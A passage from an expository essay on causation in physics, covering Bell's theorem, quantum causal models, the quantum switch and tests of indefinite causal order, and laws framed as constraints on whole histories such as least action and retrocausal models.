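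The same reader pointed out that the search through all histories is itself a causal computation, since the computer carries it out step by step. The computer's steps are not events in the grid's world, so they don't put that world's events in order. But they create a problem for the suggestion that only causal universes are real. If experience requires causes and effects somewhere behind it, the computer supplies them, so the time travellers meet that requirement.

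The row of three living cells raises another difficulty. Under the looped law, one of its two histories is identical, cell for cell, to its history in ordinary Life. On a large grid, the same could be true of a history with people in it. If only causal universes were real, those people would exist under the ordinary law but not under the looped one, even though the same things happened to them under both.

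In Gödel's universe, every small region has an ordinary causal order, and the loops appear only on journeys that hardly anyone could make. A brain there could work exactly as brains do here. The suggestion would exclude that brain's experiences only if it required the whole universe to have a causal order, and Yudkowsky gives no reason why a mind should need that.

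## Does quantum theory fit a definite causal order?

Quantum theory challenges the causal picture in two ways. Entangled particles share a joint quantum state even when they are far apart, and ordinary causal models can reproduce the correlations between measurements on them only with influences that nobody can detect. These correlations threaten locality and separate changeability, but events can still have an acyclic order. Quantum theory also seems to allow two operations to happen with no fact about which came first, which would threaten the order itself.

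### Bell's theorem as a claim about arrows

A source sends one photon of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart. Each of them sets a polariser to one of two angles and records +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. The settings are x for Alice and y for Bob, each 0 or 1, and their results are a and b. Alice and Bob choose their settings so late that light could not carry either setting to the other side before the result there is recorded.

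The natural causal model has a hidden variable λ, which stands for everything the photons bring from the source. It has arrows to both results. The only other arrows run from x to a and from y to b. The product formula then gives

P(a, b | x, y) = Σ P(λ) × P(a | x, λ) × P(b | y, λ)

where the sum runs over all values of λ. Any remaining chance can be moved into λ, so that λ fixes what each photon would do at each angle. Let A₀ and A₁ be Alice's results at her two settings, and B₀ and B₁ Bob's. All four are +1 or −1, and

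A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁)

One of the two brackets is always zero and the other is +2 or −2, so the whole expression is +2 or −2 for every pair of photons. If E with the settings as subscripts is the average product of the results over many pairs, then

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁ ≤ 2

This is the CHSH inequality, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published it in 1969 as a testable version of John Bell's 1964 theorem.

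Quantum theory predicts a larger value. For a suitable entangled pair, the average product is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the polarisers. If Alice uses 0° and 45°, and Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°, the polarisers are 22.5° apart for three of the four combinations and 67.5° apart when both settings are 1. Three of the averages are 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2, so S = 2√2, or about 2.83. This is the most quantum theory allows, and experiments have confirmed that S exceeds 2.

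The same finding can be described as a game. Alice and Bob win if their results agree, except when both settings are 1, when their results must differ. With random settings, their chance of winning is 1/2 + S/8, which is at most 75% in the natural causal model and at most about 85.4% in quantum theory.

Some arrow must therefore be missing from the model. Alice's setting might influence Bob's result, or something might link the settings to λ. (Price and Wharton favour an influence that runs from the measurements back to the source.)

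### Influences that cancel exactly

A simple causal model gives the right numbers for these four combinations. Let λ be the result of a fair coin toss, which both photons carry. Alice's result is λ. Bob's result is also λ, but flipped if both settings are 1, and then flipped at random 14.6% of the time. This wins the game 85.4% of the time. The graph is acyclic and has an arrow from Alice's setting to Bob's result.

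Alice can't use that arrow to send a message, because the coin is fair and so Bob records +1 half the time whatever she does. But suppose the coin came up +1 on 51% of tosses and Bob kept his setting at 1. He would record +1 on 50.7% of runs if Alice's setting was 0 and on 49.3% if it was 1. With 20,000 pairs, he could read one bit from Alice correctly about 98% of the time, before light from her could reach him. Quantum theory rules out such signals, so the coin must be exactly fair.

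The physicists Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens proved that every classical causal model of Bell's correlations has this problem. As Adlam summarises their result, such a model needs causal connections between events that appear statistically independent, and its probabilities must be tuned so that the hidden influences cancel exactly in all observable data. Researchers who infer causes from data normally assume that such cancellations don't happen, an assumption called faithfulness. Without it, they couldn't conclude from the lack of a correlation that there is no cause.

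Exact cancellation can occur when someone arranges it. In a one-time pad cipher, a random key determines whether each bit of a message is kept or reversed. If the key is perfectly random, the encrypted text is uncorrelated with the message. This cancellation occurs because someone made the key random, and a slightly biased key would leave some correlation. In Bell's experiment, however, nobody has found a way to bias the hidden coin. A classical model must therefore contain a mechanism that no intervention can affect, which fits badly with the idea that each part of a causal model can be changed separately.

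### Causal models with quantum nodes

One repair keeps the graph but changes what its nodes represent. Adlam describes a version that Jonathan Barrett, Robin Lorenz and Ognyan Oreshkov developed, in which each node is a place where an agent could act on a quantum system. A system comes in, the agent may do anything to it that quantum theory allows, and a system goes out. A quantum channel, a general rule for how quantum states change, connects the systems leaving a node's parents to the system arriving at the node. The description of the whole process must be the product of these channels, one for each node. The channels must also commute, which means that their product is the same in any order.

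These quantum causal models keep the acyclic graph, parents, product formula and interventions of classical causal models. Given a full description of a process, an algorithm can determine whether the process satisfies the quantum Markov condition for some graph, so experimenters can check their apparatus for unintended links. For Bell's experiment, the graph has arrows from the source to the two laboratories but none between the laboratories, and the model needs no fine-tuning.

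Unlike classical causal models, these models do not assume that every node has a value. In a classical model, anyone who knew λ would find Alice's and Bob's results independent of each other. In the quantum model the common cause is the entangled pair, and the results remain correlated even for someone who knows its state completely. Quantum models also give probabilities only for the results of whichever operations people choose to carry out, rather than a single table of probabilities for everything in the graph.

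Adlam accepts that such models function as causal models and calls them at least quasi-causal, but doubts that they explain quantum processes in a new way. The doubt seems justified for Bell's correlations, which remain even when the quantum common cause is known. The graph is still informative, because it correctly implies that no intervention on Alice's side will change what Bob sees.

### Two observers who disagree about who went first

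Anyone who prefers a hidden influence between Alice and Bob has to say which way it runs. Their measurements lie outside each other's light cones, so observers in relative motion can disagree about which came first. In 2011 the physicist Nicolas Gisin used this disagreement to argue that no nonlocal model of the correlations can respect relativity. Rutzinger (2026), in *Gisin's Argument and the Limits of Causal Explanations in Relativistic Spacetime*, shows that this works only for deterministic models and then extends the argument.

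An observer who sees Alice measure first concludes that Alice's result cannot depend on a setting Bob has not yet chosen, so a = f(x, λ). By the same reasoning, an observer who sees Bob measure first concludes that b = g(y, λ). Both observers can read the same written records, so both formulas must hold. Together they make up the local model, for which S is at most 2.

Gisin suggested handling chance by adding random numbers to λ in advance. Rutzinger objects that the assumptions then have to be convincing for theories with genuine chance, and may not be. One natural condition for ruling out backward influence is that a complete description of an event's past makes it independent of its future. This condition fails in a process where each step adds new randomness, even though there is no backward influence, because the second state holds information about the third that the first state lacks.

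Rutzinger therefore states the assumption in terms of causal arrows. Each observer has their own causal model, and the models must agree on the recorded settings and results in every run. Such models cannot reproduce Bell's correlations if the settings have no relevant causes, no observer gives a variable a cause that they place in its future, and all observers draw the same arrows.

The result holds even if observers agree only on which variables are connected, not on which way the arrows point. Suppose observers who think Alice went first draw an arrow from her setting to Bob's result. Observers who think Bob went first would have to draw it from his result to her setting, and then her choice would not be free. An arrow between the two results is still allowed, but it can't explain the measurements. With three settings on each side, a certain sum of averages can't exceed 4 in models with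 such an arrow, and an experiment measured 5.16 ± 0.02.

Each way of resolving this has a drawback. Relativistic versions of Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, add a preferred way of slicing spacetime into moments. Influences always run forward through those moments, though for some observers they run backward in time. The physicist Roderich Tumulka holds that his relativistic theory, in which quantum states collapse at random, need only supply the joint probabilities of events, with no direction of influence. This fits Russell's view that physics doesn't need the notion of cause. Different observers could also have entirely different causal graphs, but then, as Rutzinger points out, it is less clear how a causal graph could describe something real.

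These theorems apply only to classical graphs, but a similar problem may arise for quantum causal models elsewhere. Rutzinger reports recent work by Yīng and colleagues on thought experiments in which one observer treats another as a quantum system and measures them. If every result that anyone observes is an absolute fact, even very general nonclassical causal models must violate faithfulness in these experiments.

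### Probabilities without a given order

Physicists need to know how measurements are ordered before they can begin an ordinary quantum calculation. The review *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (Costa, Rubino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two procedures. If Alice measures before Bob, physicists calculate the probability of her result, update the quantum state, and then calculate the probability of Bob's result. If the two are outside each other's light cones, physicists use one joint state for both.

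In 2012 Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner proposed a single rule that covers both cases and others besides:

P(a, b) = Tr[(M_a ⊗ N_b)ᵀ W]

M_a is a table of numbers that describes what happens in Alice's laboratory when her result is a, including how the system that enters becomes the system that leaves. N_b does the same for Bob. W, the process matrix, describes everything outside the laboratories, including any connection from one laboratory's exit to the other's entrance. The symbol ⊗ combines Alice's and Bob's tables into one, which is multiplied by W, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The ᵀ swaps rows and columns and is a convention. W is acceptable if it gives proper probabilities whatever Alice and Bob do.

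Some process matrices have a definite order, because nothing that Bob does can affect Alice, or the reverse. Others amount to a coin toss that decides who goes first:

W = q × W(Alice first) + (1 − q) × W(Bob first)

If W can't be written in this way, the causal order of the two laboratories is indefinite.

In a simple game that illustrates this, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and try to guess the other's. If one of them acts first, that person has no information about the other's bit, so both are right at most half the time, even if a coin decides the order. This limit, called a causal inequality, holds whether or not quantum theory is true. Costa and colleagues report a process matrix that would let Alice and Bob win about 62% of the time, and a proof that no process matrix would let them win more than about 76%. With classical bits, beating such a limit takes at least three laboratories.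 Nobody knows how to build a process that violates a causal inequality. Adlam notes that every process known to occur in nature satisfies all causal inequalities, unless experimenters select which runs to keep.

### The quantum switch

Physicists have built a milder kind of process, the quantum switch, which Giulio Chiribella and colleagues proposed in 2009. A target system in the state |ψ⟩ passes once through Alice's device, which performs the operation U_A, and once through Bob's, which performs U_B. A second system, the control, has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. If the control is in |0⟩, the target goes to Alice first, and if it is in |1⟩, to Bob first. Quantum theory also allows the control to start in an equal superposition, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The final state is then

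(|0⟩ ⊗ U_B U_A|ψ⟩ + |1⟩ ⊗ U_A U_B|ψ⟩)/√2

where the operation written nearest to |ψ⟩ acts first.

In one example, the target is a photon's polarisation. Alice's device swaps horizontal and vertical polarisation, and Bob's reverses the sign of the vertical part. If a vertical photon passes through Alice's device first, it becomes horizontal, and Bob's device then leaves it unchanged. If it passes through Bob's device first, its sign is reversed, and Alice's device then makes it horizontal. Both orders produce horizontal polarisation but with opposite signs, so the control ends up in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If the two operations had commuted, as two identical ones do, the control would have stayed in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.

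One measurement of the control can therefore distinguish these two cases, although the target has passed through each device only once. Choosing between the two orders at random would not make this possible. A circuit with a fixed order can reproduce the switch only if it uses at least one device more than once.

The switch nevertheless violates no causal inequality. If nobody measures the control, the two parts of the state can't interfere, so Alice's and Bob's results have the same probabilities as if a coin had decided the order. If a third person, Charlie, measures the control at the end, he acts after both of them, so his measurement can't change those probabilities. His result may depend on everything Alice and Bob did, but a definite order allows that too. The complete statistics are therefore the same as if a coin toss had set Alice's and Bob's order and Charlie had acted last. According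 to Costa and colleagues, later work extended this conclusion to any number of operations whose order a quantum system controls.

Earlier experiments had to certify the indefinite order in other ways, for example with a causal witness. The value of this quantity rules out a definite order if the devices work as quantum theory describes, but a sceptic could question whether they do.

### A test with a distant partner

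In 2023 Tein van der Lugt, Jonathan Barrett and Chiribella found a test that relies only on settings and results. In this test, the control is entangled with a second system, which is sent to Bob, far from the switch. Two Alices work inside the switch, and Charlie measures the control afterwards. Each party has a one-bit setting and a one-bit result, written x₁ and a₁ for Alice 1, x₂ and a₂ for Alice 2, y and b for Bob, and z and c for Charlie.

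The test assumes that some variable fixes in each run which Alice acts first, and that everyone chooses their settings freely. It adds an assumption that ordinary causal inequalities lack, which is that causal order respects the light cones. Nothing can then pass between Bob and the others, or from Charlie back to the Alices. It follows that

P(b = 0, a₂ = x₁ | y = 0) + P(b = 1, a₁ = x₂ | y = 0) + P(b ⊕ c = yz | x₁ = x₂ = 0) ≤ 7/4

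where b ⊕ c is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ.

The first two terms can't add up to more than 1, because b is either 0 or 1. They reach 1 only if Alice 2 always knows Alice 1's bit when b = 0, and Alice 1 always knows Alice 2's bit when b = 1. Bob's result then reveals which Alice went first. Since he can't influence the order from where he is, his result at setting 0 must already have been fixed.

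The last term is Bob and Charlie's chance of winning Bell's game. Consider only the runs with one order, and write results as +1 and −1, so that Bob's result at setting 0 is always +1. With angle brackets for averages, S becomes

⟨C₀⟩ + ⟨C₁⟩ + ⟨B₁C₀⟩ − ⟨B₁C₁⟩ = ⟨(1 + B₁)C₀⟩ + ⟨(1 − B₁)C₁⟩

Since C₀ and C₁ are at most 1, this is at most (1 + ⟨B₁⟩) + (1 − ⟨B₁⟩) = 2. The step works only if Charlie's averages don't depend on Bob's setting, nor Bob's on Charlie's, which is why the test needs the assumption about light cones. The other order gives the same limit. The chance of winning is therefore at most 3/4, and the total at most 7/4. Van der Lugt, Barrett and Chiribella proved that the bound also holds when Bob's result reveals the order imperfectly.

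In the quantum switch, if Bob measures at setting 0, he gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the control takes the same value. One Alice then acts first and can send her bit to the other in the target, so the first two terms are 1/2 each. If both Alices send 0, the target leaves each of them in the state in which it arrived, so it carries no record of the order. Bob and Charlie's entanglement therefore survives, and they win Bell's game 85.4% of the time. Adding this probability to the first two terms gives 3/2 + √2/4, or about 1.854.

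Two groups have measured this sum with photons, one in Nanjing (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental device-independent certification of indefinite causal order*) and one in Vienna (Richter, Antesberger and colleagues, 2026, *Towards an Experimental Device-Independent Verification of Indefinite Causal Order*). Both experiments use the photon's polarisation as the target.

| | Qu and colleagues | Richter and colleagues |
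|---|---|---|
| Measured sum (limit 1.75) | 1.8090 ± 0.0024 | 1.8328 ± 0.0045 |
| Distance above the limit | 24 standard deviations | 18 standard deviations |
| Control | which of two paths the photon takes | early or late arrival, about 150 nanoseconds apart |
| Bob and Charlie | 20 metres apart | less than 1 metre apart |
| Their settings | random, chosen in each run | listed in advance in the code |

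The Vienna value is closer to the quantum prediction, but the Nanjing design rules out more alternative explanations. In Nanjing, Qu and colleagues switched Bob's and Charlie's settings so fast that even a signal at the speed of light could not have carried a setting or result from one to the other in time. In Vienna, Bob's detector fired first and triggered the routers that sent the other photon through the switch, so an influence from Bob was physically possible. Both groups also had to assume that the photons they detected were a fair sample of the total, though in Vienna only about 1% got through the apparatus.

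Neither experiment reads the Alices' results inside their laboratories. In the Nanjing experiment, the photon's path stores both results until the two orders have recombined, because reading them earlier could reveal the order and destroy the superposition. Qu and colleagues expect that every foreseeable version will need a late readout. Richter and colleagues suggest coupling the photon to a small probe that stays in each laboratory and stores the result without recording when the photon arrived. Guo and colleagues, a third group, have also carried out the test.

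Even a version without loopholes would show only that one of the assumptions is false. Someone who explains Bell's correlations by hidden faster-than-light influences has already rejected the assumption about light cones, and could reject it here too and keep a definite order.

### One event or two?

A further difficulty is that each Vienna photon is shorter than the distance between the two Alices, so there are two separate times when it might be in a given laboratory. Alice 1 could open her door at each of those times and close it in between without disturbing anything. Perhaps she takes part in two events, each with an ordinary place in time.

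V. Vilasini and Renato Renner make this a general objection. As Adlam reports it, any experiment in an ordinary spacetime without loops that sends no signal faster than light has a more detailed description with a fixed acyclic order. That description splits each laboratory into several, according to where and when things happen. The switch then contains four events: Alice early, Bob early, Alice late and Bob late. The photon goes from early Alice to late Bob, from early Bob to late Alice, or in a superposition of both routes. An agent could in principle intervene at each event without affecting anything outside that event's future light cone. On this view, only an experiment in which spacetime itself was indefinite could show a truly indefinite order.

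Ormrod, Vanrietvelde and Barrett, in *Causal structure in the presence of sectorial constraints*, reach a similar verdict without assuming that causes must have precise locations. They find that the photonic switch has a cyclic causal structure in a coarse description and an acyclic one in a finer description, and conclude that its order is indefinite only in a weak sense. In some versions of the experiment, for example, the photon hits a device at a different spot on each route. Someone could alter one spot without altering the other, and the final state would then depend on four operations instead of two.

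Costa and colleagues concede that every experiment so far can also be described as a quantum state evolving through time in the normal way. They deny that this settles the matter, because an operation can be a single event and still be spread out in time. A train that may arrive at noon or at one still arrives only once. Likewise, a photon in a superposition of two arrival times passes through a device once, not twice. A counter that recorded each use of a device without revealing the time would show one use of Alice's device and one of Bob's.

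Counting four events is also less natural than it looks. In a 2018 experiment by Goswami and colleagues, the photon was so long that its first and second passages overlapped almost completely, leaving no separate intervals to count. If an empty laboratory counts as an event because the photon might have been there, it is hard to say where to stop counting. When the operations lose information, a description with a fixed order needs a number of events that grows at least exponentially with the size of the target.

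The review makes a further argument against waiting for quantum gravity. In a thought experiment by Magdalena Zych and colleagues, two laboratories each act when their own clock shows a set time. A heavy mass near one laboratory slows its clock, so its operation falls in the future light cone of the other's. Moving the mass to the other laboratory reverses the order, and a mass in a superposition of both positions would make the order indefinite. But there would then be no single classical spacetime in which to locate the operations, so a rule requiring events to have precise locations would exclude this case too.

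The reply is weaker for existing devices. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters must still adjust their equipment to do the same thing to the target on both routes, and that the number of operations therefore remains somewhat ambiguous. The two sides mostly agree about what a photon will do but differ over what to call an event. If the variables of a causal model are the conditions at particular places and times, the photonic switch has an acyclic model and is consistent with the claim that the universe is causal. If each device is instead given one variable, as is usual with machines, no acyclic model fits. Ordinary feedback has a similar effect, since wages and prices influence each other over a year, though not at any one instant. But wages and prices change many times in the year, while the photon visits each device once.

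### Order without direction

Adlam thinks the switch does involve a superposition of orders, because both routes pass through the same physical gates rather than each having its own pair. But Adlam denies that it is a superposition of causes, because Alice's operation doesn't make Bob's happen in either part of the state. Only the sequence of the operations differs, which matters because quantum operations often give different results in different sequences.

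A set of laboratories has a causal order if the signals they could send each other are compatible with some orderings of the laboratories and incompatible with others. Two laboratories have a causal order if a channel carries messages from one to the other. Two laboratories that share only an entangled pair have none, because neither can signal to the other and either sequence fits. Two laboratories connected by a process that violates a causal inequality also have none, because no sequence fits.

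The definition does not specify which end of a causal order comes first. Adlam compares causal order to the rungs of a symmetrical ladder, which have a definite sequence although neither end is the beginning. Suppose four laboratories perform reversible operations A, B, C and D on one system in turn. The reversed process undoes D first, then C, B and A, and it describes the same physical relations equally well. Swapping B and C, however, would give a different process.

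The arrows can't be reversed in this way for every rule. For example, a rule might turn two numbers A and B into C = A and D = A + B. Then D depends on A, but when the rule is run backwards, A is recovered from C alone and doesn't depend on D. In a reversible quantum process, if an output depends on an input, then that input also depends on that output when the process is reversed.

A causal order is more than a set of undirected links, because choosing the direction of one link settles the direction of all the others. In a graph with only undirected links, one can choose each direction separately, which may create a loop. Agents who control only some of the variables can make the choice of direction, and the order guarantees that the resulting causal model is acyclic. The light cones of relativity work the same way. Adlam thinks this is also true of the condition behind the Kramers–Kronig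 relations, which Frisch took as evidence of causation in physics, because it restricts the sequence of signals without requiring a basic difference between past and future.

Adlam also uses the definition to reinterpret Wood and Spekkens's theorem. If ordinary causation arises from causal order, and Bell's correlations have no causal order, we should expect classical causal models to fit them badly. A defender of hidden influences could answer that causes don't have to carry signals, as the one-time pad shows. Adlam replies that a small change to the key would turn the pad's hidden influence into a signal, while nothing anyone can do would turn Bell's correlations into one. This is a good reason not to expect a classical causal account of entanglement, but it doesn't explain why the correlations are as strong as they are.

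Adlam argues against supposing that directed causes exist beneath quantum theory, because their direction would have to vanish in the theory's time-symmetric laws and then reappear in everyday life for an unrelated reason, such as the growth of entropy. Everyday causation would then be no evidence for these hidden causes. Adlam concludes that Russell was right that fundamental physics contains no causes in the usual sense, but that it does contain a causal order with no built-in direction. Adlam leaves open the possibility, though, that processes without any causal order occur in quantum gravity or on closed timelike curves.

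## Can physics be written as constraints on whole histories?

Physicists usually start with a system's state at one time and use a law to calculate its later states. But they can also state many laws as constraints on a whole history. Such an all-at-once law determines which histories are possible, without producing later events from earlier ones. If the fundamental laws have this form, the steps people use to calculate the future may not correspond to anything in nature.

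### Least action

The oldest law of this kind is Fermat's principle, which predates Newton's laws and says that light takes the quickest path between two points. Light is slower in water than in air, so a ray from a lamp to a coin at the bottom of a pool bends at the surface, which shortens its path through the water. *The Universe is not a Computer* (Wharton, 2012) stresses that the calculation starts with both ends of the path and produces the angle at which the ray sets out. Someone tracing the ray step by step would instead start with the lamp and the angle, and would learn only at the end where the ray lands.

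In the eighteenth century, Maupertuis, Euler and Lagrange extended this idea to the rest of mechanics. The quantity that matters there is the action. For a one-kilogram ball at height x with speed v, it is

S = ∫ (½v² − gx) dt

The action adds up the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy over the whole flight. Suppose the ball leaves a hand at height zero and returns two seconds later, and take g as 10 metres per second squared. Many paths do this, such as x = h × t(2 − t), which peaks at h metres after one second. The action for this path is (4/3)(h² − 10h), which is 0 if the ball never leaves the hand, −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −32 again for 6 metres. The action is lowest for the 5-metre peak, which is exactly the height Newton's law gives for a two-second flight.

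To compare a path x(t) with every other path, add a deviation η(t) that is zero at both ends. After an integration by parts, the action changes by

−∫ (a + g) η dt + ½ ∫ (dη/dt)² dt

where a is the acceleration along the original path. If a = −g throughout, the first term vanishes and the second is positive, so any deviation increases the action. If a differed from −g at some moment, a small enough deviation of the right sign around that moment would reduce it. The path of least action is therefore the one that obeys Newton's law. (In more complicated problems, the action along the true path may only be stationary, which means that small deviations leave it unchanged to first order.)

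The two methods give the same flight from different information. We use Newton's law to calculate the landing from the height and speed at the start, and least action to calculate the speed of the throw, 10 metres per second, from the start and the landing.

### No site comes first

A row of five sites illustrates how to solve an equation from its whole boundary. Each site holds a number, and each of the three inner numbers must be the average of its two neighbours. If the ends are 0 and 4, the inner numbers are 1, 2 and 3. If the right end rises to 8, they become 2, 4 and 6, without any site changing first and passing the change on to the next.

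The same rule can also be rearranged to run forward from the left. Each number is then twice the previous one minus the one before that, so 0 and 1 lead to 2, 3 and 4. Both versions allow the same rows, but they give different results for interventions. Suppose someone sets the middle site to 6. If the ends are held at 0 and 4, the row becomes 0, 3, 6, 5, 4, and the sites on both sides change. If the rule runs forward, the row becomes 0, 1, 6, 11, 16, and only the sites to the right change. Which result is correct depends on what stays fixed, and the equation doesn't determine that.

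Some equations are almost useless when solved step by step from one side. One example is the equation for the temperature in a metal plate that has settled down. The temperature at each point is the average of those around it, and the temperatures along the whole edge determine the interior. On a square grid, each number is the average of its four neighbours, so each row can be calculated from the two below it. However, an error that alternates in sign from site to site grows almost sixfold with each row, so after ten rows a rounding error is tens of millions of times larger. Errors grow much less when wave equations are solved forward in time, which is why data on one slice of spacetime can be enough to calculate the rest.

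### Could anyone live there?

Suppose a world obeyed only averaging rules like the plate's, with one direction across the plate as time. An agent in this world would need a memory, but traces would fade quickly. An alternating pattern along the edge shrinks almost sixfold with each row towards the interior, so hardly anything is left after ten rows. The agent would also need to act, but any change it made would spread in every direction, including into what it called the past, so its memories would depend on what it was about to do. It is hard to see how anything there could learn from experience and then use what it had learned. This argument covers only simple averaging rules, though, and other boundary-value laws can have much richer solutions.

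A world with all-at-once laws doesn't have to be like this. The successive grids of Conway's Game of Life can be stacked into a block, with a law that allows the block if every cell has the right relation to the nine cells beneath it. This law constrains the whole history rather than producing each grid from the last, yet anyone living in the block would find ordinary causes and effects. Whether agents can exist therefore depends less on the form of the law than on the histories it allows. Agents need histories in which one slice reliably determines others, and in which something like the past hypothesis leaves records of an event on only one side of it in time.

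### The universe as a computer

Wharton argues that physicists have mistaken their own way of solving problems for the way the universe works. Physicists describe the present mathematically, apply a law to get a later state, and translate the result into a prediction. This method suits people, who know something about the past and want to know the future. He thinks it is anthropocentric to assume that the universe must calculate itself in the same order.

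Wharton's main evidence comes from quantum theory. The uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the direction of a particle exactly, so the full starting information that a step-by-step calculation needs is never available. A least-action calculation doesn't need it. The quantum state is also defined on a space with three dimensions for every particle, so ten particles require thirty dimensions. In Wharton's view, the state needs so many dimensions only because it must cover every measurement that anyone might make later. If the actual later measurement is part of the problem from the start, a description in ordinary spacetime might be enough. The quantum state would then resemble a poker player's list of the hands an opponent could hold, which shrinks when the cards are turned over even though the cards stay the same. This is more a research programme than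 a theory, and Wharton wrote in 2012 that work on a complete version had barely begun.

Philosophers have asked what a law would be if it didn't produce anything. Adlam (2021), in *Laws of Nature as Constraints*, defines a constraint as a set of complete histories. Each law requires the actual history to belong to its set. Newton's second law, for example, rules out every history in which an object's acceleration differs from the net force on it divided by its mass. A law could also require two measurements at different times to give the same result. Anyone who knew this law and saw the first result could infer the second, but neither result would produce the other.

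Adlam's definition separates chance from ignorance of the rest of history. Suppose a law requires that, over the whole of history, exactly 80% of the runs of some process end in A and 20% in B. No run is left to chance, but the results will seem random to people who see only part of history. If the process happened just ten times and the first eight runs gave A, the last two would have to give B, and a gambler who thought B was due would be right. With enough runs, nobody could tell the results from real chance. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (Adlam 2022) adds the case of a world determined by its first and last states together, but by neither alone. Nothing in that world would be random, but its inhabitants could not calculate their future from their past.

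Every history in a set of histories is consistent, so no law of this kind can lead to the grandfather paradox, and a world with time loops needs no extra law to prevent it. But the definition allows any division of histories into allowed and forbidden, so it doesn't explain why the laws physicists have found are mostly local and can mostly be solved forward in time.

Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, defend a similar view, that laws govern by limiting what is possible for spacetime as a whole. Their candidates for such laws include least action, Einstein's equation for gravity and the past hypothesis, which limits only one end of history. They disagree with followers of David Lewis, who hold that laws only summarise what happens. They agree with the philosopher Tim Maudlin that laws really govern events, but reject his view that laws do so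 by producing later states from earlier ones in a direction that belongs to time itself. *Laws of Physics* (2023), which presents the same view as the 2021 paper, adds that if laws work equally well in both directions of time, two histories that are mirror images in time can count as one possibility described twice.

Chen and Goldstein leave the form of the laws for physicists to discover. Their argument removes a reason to reject all-at-once laws in advance, but it is not evidence that the actual laws are of this kind.

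Constructor theory, due to David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto, replaces histories with tasks. As Adlam describes it, its laws specify which tasks are possible, meaning that something could carry them out repeatedly with any desired accuracy. One version of the second law of thermodynamics already has this form: no engine can run in a cycle and turn heat completely into work. The law limits what anyone can reliably bring about, but it doesn't forbid any single event, so a fluke might still do this once. This makes it closer to an agent's concerns than most fundamental laws are.

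The British physicist Julian Barbour goes further and removes time from the basic description. One motivation is the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, a proposed equation for the quantum state of the universe:

H|ψ⟩ = 0

In ordinary quantum theory, H determines how fast a state changes, so this state never changes. Adlam concludes that it must describe all of history rather than a single time. Barbour takes the basic facts to be complete arrangements of the universe, each a single moment, with no time in which they follow one another. Some contain fossils, photographs and brains with memories, and he thinks these apparent records create the impression that time passes. He needs the equation to favour arrangements whose records agree with one another. Otherwise nobody would have a reason to trust any record, including those on which physics depends.

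### Do the two forms differ at all?

Newton's law and least action allow exactly the same flights of a ball. Wharton argues that the choice between them is still more than a matter of taste, because they take different inputs and give different outputs. But he also holds that the way people solve problems is no guide to nature. By that standard his argument is weak, because the inputs are just the information people start with when they solve a problem.

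His better reply is that some all-at-once models have no step-by-step counterpart. *Quantum States as Ordinary Information* (Wharton 2014) gives an example borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each site is either + or −, and some pairs of sites are linked. The probability of a complete arrangement doubles with every link whose two sites agree. Site 1 is known to be + and is linked to sites 2 and 3. There may also be a site 4, linked to the same two sites.

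Without site 4, the arrangement with + at both sites 2 and 3 has two agreeing links and a weight of 4. The two mixed arrangements each have a weight of 2, and the arrangement with two minuses has a weight of 1. With site 4, each weight becomes a sum over that site's two values. For two pluses, the sum is 16 + 4 = 20.

| Sites 2 and 3 | Probability without site 4 | Probability with site 4 |
|---|---|---|
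| + + | 4/9 | 20/41 |
| + − | 2/9 | 8/41 |
| − + | 2/9 | 8/41 |
| − − | 1/9 | 5/41 |

Sites 2 and 3 agree with a probability of about 56% without site 4 and 61% with it. This is unremarkable if the sites are places on a surface. But the sites can also be events in time, with site 1 first, sites 2 and 3 next, and site 4 last. The mathematics stays the same, but the probability that sites 2 and 3 agree now depends on whether someone adds site 4 afterwards.

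A program could still generate these histories in time order if it were given in advance whether site 4 would be there. It would choose sites 2 and 3 from the correct column and then choose site 4. But no single rule for sites 2 and 3 works whatever someone later decides to do. So the objection holds for any one arrangement, but not once people can choose between arrangements. Adlam grants that extra hidden variables or a specially adjusted starting state can always restore an ordinary direction of influence, but the new version may contain unexplained coincidences.

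Retrocausality is the influence of later events on earlier ones. Bell's theorem assumes that the detector settings have no such influence on the particles' hidden state, an assumption Wharton calls the "Independence Fallacy". The name is unfair, because the assumption is reasonable in any world where earlier states produce later ones, but a simple model shows how much depends on it.

Wharton adapts the model from the physicist Lawrence Schulman. Two particles leave a source with their spins pointing the same way. Each detector forces the spin that reaches it to point either along the detector's own direction or exactly opposite. If the detectors' directions differ by an angle θ, the spin must turn through θ somewhere between them when the results agree, and through θ + π when they don't, in both cases give or take some full turns. Schulman's rule gives a total turn of α a weight of almost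 exactly 1/α². Adding up the weights for all numbers of full turns gives

1/(4 sin²(θ/2)) if the results agree, and 1/(4 cos²(θ/2)) if they differ

The probability of agreement is therefore cos²(θ/2), which matches the quantum prediction for such a pair and violates Bell's inequality. The spins exist in ordinary space throughout, but their direction at the source depends on settings that Alice and Bob haven't chosen yet. Their choices remain free in this model, whereas in superdeterministic theories hidden causes in the past control the settings. The model's weakness is that the only reason to use the weight 1/α² is that it gives the right predictions.

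### Five bits on a tile

Price and Wharton have proposed an explanation of entanglement that doesn't depend on any such model. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) starts from selection bias, in which the way someone picks cases creates a correlation that the full set doesn't have. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, the results are independent. But if they ignore every round with two tails, Alice has a head in two-thirds of the remaining rounds and in only half of those where Bob has a head.

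Correlations of this kind are usually a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. Price and Wharton imagine a college that admits only people who are clever or athletic, traits that are independent in the general population. Any student there who isn't athletic must therefore be clever. Holly is one of these students. If she had been less clever, the college would have turned her down, and she wouldn't have been athletic instead.

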